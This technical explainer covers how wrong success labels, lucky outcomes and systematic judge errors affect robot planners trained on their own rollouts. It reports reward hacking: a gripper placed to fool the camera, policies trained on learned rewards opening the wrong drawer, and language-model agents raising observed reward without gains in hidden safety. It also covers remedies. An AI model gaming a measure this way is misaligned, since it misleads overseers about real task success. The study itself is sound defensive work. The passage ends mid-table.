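Training on plans that worked assumes that the success labels are correct and that a plan that worked once is likely to work again. A label is wrong if, for example, the napkin has fallen behind the bin but the judge reports that it is inside. If the robot picks up the cup first and happens to find the dishwasher open, the success label is correct, but the plan worked mainly because the door was open. A better judge can fix the wrong label but not the effect of luck, which developers can reduce by averaging over many attempts.

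### How clean the filtered data are

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes (its true positive rate, TPR) and 30% of failures (its false positive rate, FPR). If the planner succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, the share of real successes among the accepted rollouts is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot s}{\text{TPR}\cdot s + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-s)}$$

| Planner's success rate | Accepted out of 100 rollouts | Real successes among them | Precision |
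|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84 | 81 | 96% |
| 50% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 30% | 48 | 27 | 56% |
| 10% | 36 | 9 | 25% |

The same judge produces a clean training set for easy tasks and a set of mostly false successes for hard ones. If the planner succeeds half the time, the judge must be nine times as likely to accept a success as a failure to reach 90% precision. If the planner succeeds a tenth of the time, the judge must be 81 times as likely, for example by accepting 81% of successes and 1% of failures.

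Balancing the training set across tasks makes this worse. Suppose the log holds 100 attempts at a task with a 90% success rate and 100 at a task with a 10% success rate. If developers keep every accepted rollout, 75% of the training set will be real successes. If they take equal numbers of accepted rollouts from each task, only about 61% will be.

A false success does less harm to a planner that writes steps than to a controller. If the plan was right but the robot dropped the cup, the example still teaches the planner a correct plan. In Wang and colleagues' household tests, planning caused about a fifth of the failures, so most false successes there would have contained a plan that didn't cause the failure. False successes still harm a planner that learns subgoal images from its own rollouts, as ORCHID does, because the last image shows the wrong final state.

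### How label errors affect the ranking of plans

If a plan succeeds with probability *p*, the judge accepts its rollouts at the rate

$$a(p) = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

This is a straight line that rises with *p* as long as TPR is greater than FPR. A better plan therefore still gets accepted more often than a worse one, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for every plan. (If its errors favour particular behaviour, the ranking can reverse.)

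In the dishwasher example, plan A works 90% of the time and plan B 30%. The judge accepts A 84% of the time and B 48%, so each round of filtering multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.75. Correct labels would multiply them by 3.

| | Share of plan A, correct labels | Share of plan A, this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After round 1 | 75% | 64% |
| After round 2 | 90% | 75% |
| After round 3 | 96% | 84% |
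| After round 4 | 99% | 90% |

The planner needs about twice as many rounds with this judge's labels as with correct ones. The delay is much longer when all the plans are poor. If two plans work 10% and 2% of the time, each round with correct labels multiplies the odds of choosing the better plan by 5. This judge accepts the plans 36% and 31.2% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds by only 1.15, and the planner needs about 11 rounds to make the progress it would make in one with correct labels.

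False positives cause all of this delay. A judge that rejects half of the successes but never accepts a failure would accept the two dishwasher plans 45% and 15% of the time, still a ratio of 3. Developers would lose half of their good rollouts, but the planner's choices would shift just as fast per round if enough data remained.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar rule for GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Their model treats every answer as either right or wrong. The share *b* of wrong answers then changes over training time *t* as

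$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The researchers checked this by adding artificial errors to the tests that scored a small language model's Python programs. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

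*J* equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The best judge on FailBench has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, so its *J* is 0.54. On contact-rich assembly, no FailBench judge had a *J* above 0.20. Learning would still go in the right direction, but slowly.

False negatives matter more under GRPO than under filtering. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² if the judge accepts every right answer, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if it rejects some. This is because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards. When nearly all answers are right and the judge accepts every right one, the spread is tiny, so GRPO sharply reduces the probability of the few wrong answers that the judge rejects. Random rejections of right answers keep the spread wide, which makes this reduction small.

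Experiments on coding tasks in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) fit the view that moderate errors do little damage. The best average test score during training was 0.892 with 5% of successes and 5% of failures mislabeled, 0.869 with 30% of each mislabeled, and 0.781 with 50%, where the labels contain no information. Accepting half of the failures and rejecting 5% of the successes gave 0.878, while accepting 5% of the failures and rejecting half of the successes gave 0.896. The runs used a single random seed, so this difference is too small to establish which error is worse, and the paper warns against concluding that one is generally preferable. These scores are also the best from each run, so they would not show a later decline.

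Both studies trained language models with random errors injected into the pass/fail verdicts. But a robot's success judge tends to repeat the same mistake in similar scenes, and more rollouts do not average out such mistakes.

### Which sensors reveal a false success

Developers can look for false successes by rechecking accepted rollouts with a different sensor. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) compared joint data with camera images for this purpose. A script controlled a simulated two-armed robot, which either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Small random changes to the object's position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. A simple check of the joint data determined whether the robot reported success, and the simulator's state gave the true outcome.

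Bedi kept 500 reported successes per task, of which 48% were false in the cube task and 32% in the peg task. One detector for false successes used the speeds of the 12 arm joints, and another used the object's position and visible area in the final camera image.

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | Real successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | joint speeds | 97% | 98% |
| Cube transfer | camera | 99% | 99% |
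| Peg insertion | joint speeds | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | camera | 94% | 99% |

Of 100 reported successes in the peg task, the joint detector would keep about 56 real and 11 false ones, raising precision from 68% to 83%. The camera detector would keep nearly all of the real ones and 2 false ones, raising precision to 97%.

The results probably greatly overstate how well joint data can identify false successes. In the cube task, the average joint speeds of real and false successes differed by about 0.1% early in the attempt. The simulator had no sensor noise, which would hide a difference that small on a physical robot. Many of the cube failures also changed the load on the arm, so they were ordinary failures that a poorly designed check had missed. In the peg task, the scripted program had access to the peg's true position and steered toward it, so the arm's path revealed how far the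 peg had moved.

The camera detector also had advantages that a general-purpose VLM judging a physical robot lacks. It learned from correct labels for the same task, and it found the object by its colour in clean rendered images. Bedi's study covers two tasks and one random seed, so its most useful result is the gap between the sensors in the peg task. A peg that rests beside its socket can leave almost no trace in the arm's motion, so developers have little chance of finding the error later if the log has no images of the final state.

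### A stricter threshold

A cheaper option is to accept a rollout only when the judge is confident. *VLAW* trains a motion model partly on rollouts that a video model generates, and a fine-tuned VLM decides which of these to keep. When the VLM simply answered yes or no, it accepted too many failures. The researchers therefore read out the probability that it assigned to "yes" and accepted a rollout only above 0.8. They compared both rules on 40 rollouts that they had labelled by hand:

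| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The threshold raised precision from 65% (15 of 23) to 83% (10 of 12). It also made the judge reject more than half of the real successes, but the FPR fell from 44% to 11%. If this judge filtered the two dishwasher plans, one round would raise plan A's share from 50% to 56% with direct answers, or to 66% with the threshold.

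Even with the threshold, precision would be low on hard tasks. If the planner succeeded only 10% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 15% with direct answers and 31% with the threshold. The error rates are also uncertain, because they come from only 18 failures. Two accepted failures out of 18 are compatible with a true FPR from about 1% to 35%.

Over two rounds, the motion model's average success on five physical tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a version trained only on successes from real rollouts. This suggests that a judge can make many errors and still be useful for training. However, the researchers did not train a version without the threshold, so we don't know how much it contributed to the gain. Discarding half of the successes also loses little here because the video model can generate more, whereas on a physical robot each rejected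 success wastes an attempt.

Accepting only what two judges both accept has a similar effect. If each judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, and their errors are independent, both will accept 81% of successes and 9% of failures. For a planner that succeeds 10% of the time, this raises precision from 25% to 50%. Two VLMs that see the same images will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. A VLM and a force or position check make a better pair.

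### False successes during execution

A success judge may also run while the robot works, to tell the planner when a step is finished. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, tested how errors in these checks affect a VLM planner that commands a VLA. The system succeeded on 57% of long tasks when the judge had access to the simulator's state, and on 52% when the planner instead took over again every eight seconds.

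The researchers then corrupted the judge's answers with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false positives lowered success drastically, while false negatives did only moderate damage. After a false positive, the planner treats the step as finished and moves on, perhaps telling the robot to place a cup it never picked up. After a false negative, the robot keeps working on a finished step until the next check.

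The comparison probably understates the harm of false negatives. Hu and colleagues drew each error independently, so at a rate of 50% a finished step needs only one extra check on average. A real judge that cannot see the cup may repeat the same wrong answer until the task runs out of time.

None of this involved training, so it does not show which error is worse for a planner that learns from the labels. But run-time errors can enter the training data. If the planner moves on too early, the log contains a sensible decision based on false information. If a script later corrected the step's result without noting what the planner was told, that decision would look like a planning failure.

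### Why lucky outcomes mislead a planner

Even with a perfect judge, a planner can learn the wrong lesson from correct outcomes. The risk is greatest when developers train a model to reproduce the reward in its input and then ask for a high one. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with a gamble that has three options:

| Option | Possible rewards | Average reward |
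|---|---|---|
| Risky | +5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Moderate | +1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe | always +1 | +1 |

In a household, the risky option might be to carry all the cups on one tray, which is fast unless the tray tips over.

Suppose the log contains each option equally often, and a model learns which choice preceded which reward. Asked for a reward of 5, it always picks the risky option, because no other option ever paid 5. Its average reward is then −5, the worst possible. Asked for a reward of 1, it picks the safe option two thirds of the time and the moderate one a third of the time, because half of the moderate attempts also paid 1. The average is

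$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

More data doesn't help, because the model has learned the frequencies in the log correctly. The error lies in the selection. Among the attempts that paid 5, the risky option won every time, although it wins only half the time in reality. Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably reach a target *z* only if

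$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

We must learn nothing new about how the world responded to the robot's actions *a* from knowing that an attempt reached the target. This holds when the same actions always lead to the same states *s*, but not when the same actions sometimes tip a tray.

Pass/fail filtering is less vulnerable to lucky outcomes. If "success" means any positive reward, the safe option always passes and the other two pass half the time, so the safe option's share grows from 33% to 50%, 67% and 80% over three rounds. Lucky gambles slow this shift, but each round's new rollouts include losing gambles, which the filter removes. If developers instead keep only the rollouts with the highest reward, the training set contains only the risky option from the first round on. However, pass/fail labels ignore how bad a failure is, so a plan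 that succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise breaks the dishes scores higher than one that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise just stops.

Whether a success is lucky also depends on what the planner can observe. With a sensor on the dishwasher door, the planner could learn to pick up the cup first only when the door is open, instead of relying on chance.

### Separating the choice from chance

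The most direct remedy is to run each plan several times from the same starting scene and use the average result. For the measured difference between two plans to be twice its standard error, the robot has to run each plan about

$$n = \frac{4\left[a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)\right]}{(a_1-a_2)^2}$$

times, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rates at which the judge accepts them. With the judge that accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, this gives:

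| True success rates | Attempts per plan, correct labels | Attempts per plan, this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 4 | 12 |
| 60% and 50% | 196 | 516 |

The formula is rough for small numbers, but it shows that wrong labels and luck compound each other. At one minute per attempt, comparing the two closely matched plans takes about 6.5 hours with correct labels and 17 hours with this judge. Repeating attempts on a physical robot is therefore practical for finding large differences between plans, while finding small differences is practical mainly in simulation.

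A value estimate uses existing rollouts instead. It predicts the average outcome across many similar situations, so a single lucky success has little influence. The estimate can still fail if the value model memorises how individual rollouts ended, which is the problem that *SimPT* describes in RECAP.

Paster and colleagues propose a third approach, called ESPER. It sorts the rollouts into groups that reflect what the agent did and not how chance turned out, in three stages:

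1. One model assigns each rollout to a group, and another tries to predict the next state from the history and the group. Training rewards the grouping when it helps to predict the agent's actions and penalises it when it helps to predict the world's response.
2. A further model estimates the average reward in each group.
3. The agent's model trains on the logged actions, with the group's average in its input in place of the reward that the attempt happened to earn.

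In the gamble, the groups should correspond to the three options. A request for a reward of 1 then leads to the safe option, the only one whose average reward is 1.

The researchers compared ESPER with plain reward conditioning and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method based on value estimates. The best possible average score is 1 on each task:

| Task | Reward conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
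|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL solved the gambling task but did worse than plain conditioning at Connect Four, so learning values is not always the safer choice. All three tasks are games with plentiful data. A robot's log is much smaller and its scenes vary more, so it is harder to tell whether a different outcome came from the robot's choice or from the situation.

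A planner with a fixed list of skills may not need a learned grouping. A script can group logged attempts by plan and type of scene, then use each group's success rate as the reward. Grouping by plan alone would give too much reward to a plan used mostly on tidy tables, where success is easier.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
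| Stricter threshold | false successes | lost real successes | needs hand-labelled rollouts to set it |
| Second judge or sensor | false successes | computing or hardware | shared blind spots |
| Hand check of accepted rollouts | false successes | about two minutes each | people also make mistakes |
| Grouping the log by plan and scene | luck | very little computing | few plans recur often enough |
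| Value estimate | luck | training another model | can memorise outcomes |
| ESPER | luck | training four extra models | untested on robot planners |
| Repeated attempts | luck | robot time and resets | impractical for small differences |

Time on a physical robot is usually the scarcest resource, so it makes sense to start with the rollouts already logged. Checking accepted rollouts by hand helps most on hard tasks. For the planner that succeeds a tenth of the time, reviewing the 36 accepted rollouts out of 100 would take 72 minutes and, if the reviewer made no mistakes, would raise precision from 25% to 100%. On easy tasks, the same effort would remove only a few false successes.

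The easiest first step in handling lucky outcomes is to group repeated plans in the log. If too few plans recur, the next step is a value estimate. Repeated attempts are worth the robot time when a plan will be used often, its failures are expensive, and the log contains only a few successes.

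## When the planner optimises the measure instead of the task

A success judge's random mistakes mostly slow learning down. A systematic mistake keeps favouring the same behaviour, so training makes that behaviour more common.

Suppose the judge's camera does not cover the floor behind the bin, and the judge usually counts a napkin that has left the table as thrown away. Plan A puts the napkin in the bin and works 60% of the time. Plan B sweeps it behind the bin. This never completes the task, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time. If the judge is always right about plan A, each round of filtered self-training multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

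| | Share of plan B | Judged success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 62% | 57% |
| After 5 rounds | 29% | 69% | 43% |
| After 10 rounds | 75% | 83% | 15% |

The judged success rate is the proxy measure here, and it rises in every round while the real success rate falls.

### A gripper in front of the camera

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. People compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning maximised the predicted reward. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

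OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people watching. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The reward model allowed for random mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person chose between the clips at random. But that does not help with the gripper, because people who watch from the same angle are likely to make the same mistake.

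Christiano and colleagues found another problem when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys. The early comparisons did not cover the behaviour that appeared later, so people have to keep giving feedback during training.

### Reward hacking

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward:

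$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that ignores only the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns twice the true reward.

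Skalse and colleagues prove that if a robot can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. If the set of policies is finite, other unhackable pairs exist under a technical condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. The first result applies to a language-model planner because training can shift its probabilities by any amount.

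However, a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards conflict. Developers should still expect any learned reward to have such flaws, but they cannot tell from the theorem which ones training will exploit.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only if the optimised policy earns a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Whether a robot's behaviour counts as reward hacking under this definition can depend on what the true reward includes.

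### The wrong drawer

The most detailed robot evidence comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*. A simulated arm is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The researchers call a failed attempt a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.

They fine-tuned a motion model with PPO, using scores from Robometer, a VLM that estimates the probability of success from eight frames and the instruction. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. They also tried Lee and colleagues' RoboReward-8B model and the training procedure published with Robometer. As a control, they used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

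Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over three or five runs:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published procedure | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The +1.6 in the last row is within the margin of error, so the learned rewards, rather than training itself, caused the rise in wrong-object failures. Robometer's published procedure ends an attempt once the estimated success probability exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the estimate exceeded this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

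Luo and colleagues then ran the models on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row covers 120 trials:

| Model | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained models is 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 25.

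If all failures are equally bad, training with Robometer improved the robot, and this isn't reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. But if opening the wrong drawer is as bad as a success is good, the simulated robot ended up slightly worse than before (+10.2 − 10.9 = −0.7).

### Why the usual checks passed

Developers usually check that a learned reward scores successes higher than failures and that the success rate rises during training, and both were true here.

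Before training, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. If the failure was a wrong-object failure, however, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The overall figure looked good because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds. In most of these the arm made little progress, and successes outscored them 91% of the time:

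$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.54 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

The success rate rose because training turned some low-scoring failures into successes, but it turned others into wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also trained from a second starting model that already had some training on learned rewards, and compared results on the same scenes before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

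Robometer's scores for drawer-opening attempts depended on the type of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. With the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. When the researchers rescored the same attempts with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero.

*Robometer* (2026) had reported a similar weakness in RoboReward, which often gave the maximum reward when a robot picked up the wrong object. On one task, a robot trained with RoboReward reached 55% success, compared with 85% for one trained with Robometer. Robometer's own training data includes videos paired with the instruction for a different task and given a target score of zero. But different tasks often differ in more than the object, so a model can probably tell them apart without learning which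 drawer an instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

### When an outcome becomes more common

Luo and colleagues explain their results with the exponential weighting used in advantage-weighted regression. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the average of all attempts. With invented scores:

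| Outcome | Share before | Score | Weight, exp(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 41% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both score above the average of 0.38, so both become more common. Wrong-object failures increase even though successes score slightly higher, because both outcomes mainly replace the low-scoring failures.

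Under strong optimisation, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. Among nearly 21,000 attempts in the study of the second starting model, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures. In another experiment, the motion model stayed fixed and training could only change which of 24 random inputs it received. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Measuring the success rate independently of the reward would have revealed the problem in this run.

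The researchers tested the rule on a second task, in which the arm has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The starting model mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. With a decoy of nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube stood there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted, before training, that stacks of the wrong cube would increase only if the decoy stood in that position:

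| Placement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the favoured position | increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in the favoured position, near-red decoy in the other | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| Decoy in the favoured position, sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | no increase | 18% | 0% |

In the last placement, Robometer could distinguish the blue decoy from the target. Because the model chose positions the same way for both colours, the combined scores favoured the target's position.

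The rule predicted the right direction in all nine comparisons that trained the full motion model, and the researchers made seven of those predictions in advance. It was less reliable at predicting the size of the change. In the main drawer experiment, it predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by about 7 points, and they rose by about 10. Training can also produce behaviour that the starting model never showed, which the rule does not cover. In the experiments with 24 fixed inputs, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 runs, so the problem is not universal.

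### Re-rendering the scene

The rule also suggests a repair, which is to remove the reward the robot earns by moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the software restores the stored simulator states, returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders the eight frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames.

This lowered the average score for the starting model's wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training with the re-rendered frames raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training with the simulator's measure. On the physical arm, the retrained models succeeded in 18.3% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%. In the stacking placement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success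 rose from 19% to 82%.

Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, did not work on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting model's 88 successes, another drawer had moved that far, and training with the rule lowered successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering needs a simulator and a list of the objects the robot is meant to move. Some instructions name those objects, as "open the middle drawer" does, but "clear the table" doesn't mention the cup or the napkin. Re-rendering also removes evidence of side effects. If the robot opens the correct drawer but knocks over a vase, the software puts the vase back before Robometer scores the attempt.

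### What a success label leaves out

Even a correct success label records only whether the robot reached the goal, not how. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore also count "clean completions". In a clean completion, the final state is stable and the robot did not cause a collision, touch a wrong or extra object, or make an unnecessary recovery.

In one example, an arm has to push a block across a line. Two recorded attempts succeed, but in one the arm hits an obstacle. The researchers' reward model gave the attempt with the collision a higher score, 0.83 against 0.62.

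This happened even though the model's training target includes safety. The target combines task progress *P*, goal correctness *G*, manipulation quality *M*, stability *E* and safety *S*, each from 0 to 1:

$$u = (0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E)(0.35 + 0.65S)$$

An attempt that is perfect except for a safety value of 0.5 gets a target score of 0.675, and another rule caps the score at 0.339 if safety is in the lowest of three bands. Good progress therefore cannot fully make up for a collision in the target score. But the reward model has to predict this score from video, and it overrates some attempts.

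Kong and colleagues trained a second model, the auditor, to detect when the reward model gives a high score to a poor attempt. A new attempt replaces an existing training example only if its predicted score is clearly higher and the auditor's risk estimate is low.

They tested this on 60 sets of five recorded attempts by a physical arm, choosing one attempt from each set:

| Selection method | Completed the task | Completed it cleanly |
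|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted score | 45 of 60 (75%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Minimum score advantage and auditor | 47 of 60 (78%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

The success rates hardly differ, so a developer who looked only at them would miss most of the improvement. The researchers did not train a physical robot on the selected recordings, so the test does not show that one would behave more cleanly afterwards. In simulation, training on the selected examples raised a VLA's success rate from 73.25% to 76.25%, but they did not measure how cleanly it completed the tasks.

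The auditor also missed many poor choices. When the reward model alone selected replacements, 219 of 310 were worse than the examples they replaced, based on *u* measured from the simulated execution. With the score advantage and the auditor, 59 of 111 were still worse.

Rewarding speed can cause another side effect. Suppose carrying cups one at a time takes four minutes and works 95% of the time. Carrying them in a stack takes two minutes and works 94% of the time, but chips a cup in one attempt out of ten. The faster plan gives about 28 successes per hour instead of 14, so a reward for successes per hour strongly favours it. It also chips three cups per hour, which the reward doesn't account for unless developers record the damage and penalise it.

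### What would be the same for a planner

All of these robot experiments trained or selected motion. The closest evidence about choosing steps comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested language-model agents in simple grid worlds designed for safety research. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the reward the agents observed but did not improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes made it worse.

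The rule about competing outcomes should also apply to planners, because it depends only on how often outcomes occur and how they score. If a planner chooses "open the upper drawer", the final image looks the same as when a controller opens that drawer by mistake, so the judge is likely to make the same error. Planners may be especially prone to this, since most of *OntoPlan*'s failures involved a wrong object or place. When a planner chooses between two objects, the comparison that matters is probably between those two choices, as in the stacking task.

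Some planner mistakes are easier to catch because the log contains the name of the object in each step. A script can compare "open the upper drawer" with the original request without a camera. The script can't catch a controller that opens the upper drawer after the planner correctly asked for the middle one.

A planner can also change the scene in ways that hide a failure. If the judge is given only the final image, a plan that ends with "close the cupboard" may score well even when the cupboard is a mess inside. Some planner rewards are computed without checking the scene at all, such as the plan-overlap reward that Liu and colleagues used for RoboGPT-R1.

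Re-rendering would have to use the objects in the person's request, not those in the planner's steps. Otherwise, if the planner wrongly chose the upper drawer, the software would leave that drawer open and the reward would still be high.

### Weighing the remedies

A better reward addresses the cause directly. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier for the drawer task on 384 labelled attempts. From the second starting model, training with this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. However, each new task needs its own labels for the classifier.

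*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a less demanding method that uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to adjust the instruction given to a VLM judge, to reduce false positives. This may not be enough if the judge ignores which object the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues subtracted Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction, wrong-object failures ranked above successes.

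Limiting how much training can change the model reduces both the harm and the benefit. Halfway through training with Robometer and the second starting model, success had risen by 3.1 points and wrong-object failures by 2.0. By the end, they had risen by 8.4 and 3.8. A limit is most useful against the collapse that strong optimisation can cause. Developers can also restrict which plans are possible, as Skalse and colleagues suggest, but a strict restriction can also remove most successes, as the 1 mm rule did.

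Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Robometer gave the starting model's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61 and its successes 0.64, while RoboReward-8B gave both 0.95, so averaging the two models' scores would not solve the problem. Multiplying Robometer's score by the success classifier's raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but was no better than using the classifier alone.

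Human checks are most efficient before training. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting model once on the test scenes, labelling each outcome by type and comparing the average score for each type. In their physical trials, the starting model's wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so this check would have given a warning. At two minutes per attempt, labelling those 120 trials takes four hours, while labelling all 5,040 attempts in one training run would take 168 hours. The labels need to cover wrong objects, collisions and other side effects, and the reviewers need a camera angle that shows them.

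This check can miss failures that are still rare. A trick that the starting planner uses once in 1,000 attempts has only a 40% chance of appearing in a sample of 512. People therefore also need to review attempts by the trained planner, especially those with the highest scores.

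## Repeated rounds and the decision to release a new version

Developers can score the starting planner's failures to anticipate problems in the next round of training. That round changes the planner's behavior, so its new rollouts contain different scenes, plans and failures. Developers who run many rounds have to decide which old data to keep, which model to continue from, and when a new planner is good enough to replace the old one.

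### How the planner shapes its own training data

In the dishwasher example, three rounds of filtered self-training lower the share of plan B, which picks up the cup first, from 50% to 4%. The robot also reaches a closed dishwasher with a full gripper less often, with the count falling from 100 to 50, 20 and 7 out of 300 attempts per round. This is better for the household, but it gives the robot fewer chances to learn how to recover from that position. If someone later hands it a cup while the door is closed, the planner may no longer produce a working plan. This is called forgetting, which happens when a model gets worse at something its recent training data rarely covers.

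A single stage of training on narrow data can greatly reduce a model's performance. Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, fine-tuned a VLA on human corrections from one robot. Its success at assembling a stool fell from 63% to 2%. With corrections from four robots, it rose to 80%. The researchers suggest that the first model had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

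A judge's mistakes can also build up over the rounds. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated arm that puts a cube into a tray. A script controls the arm, and training adjusts the script's settings, such as where and how high above the tray the gripper opens. In each of six rounds, the arm makes 100 attempts, and a program refits the settings to the accepted attempts.

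In one version, a small VLM judge chose the training examples using images from a low front camera. After training, 75.8% of attempts succeeded, and 15.4% left the cube on the table behind the tray. In a control version, the researchers shuffled the VLM's verdicts among the true successes, and separately among the true failures. This kept the number of each kind of error in the round the same, but the errors no longer favoured a particular behaviour. After training on the shuffled verdicts, 92.8% of attempts succeeded, and only 1.2% left the cube behind the tray. The difference was clear in four of eight combinations of judge, task and camera. Developers therefore can't predict from a judge's error rates alone how much damage it will do over several rounds.

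### Old data, new data and where to restart

Keeping all the data protects against forgetting, but it can slow learning. Suppose the first training set for the dishwasher task contains plans A and B equally often, and each round adds the same number of successful rollouts:

| | Share of plan A, newest data only | Share of plan A, all data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
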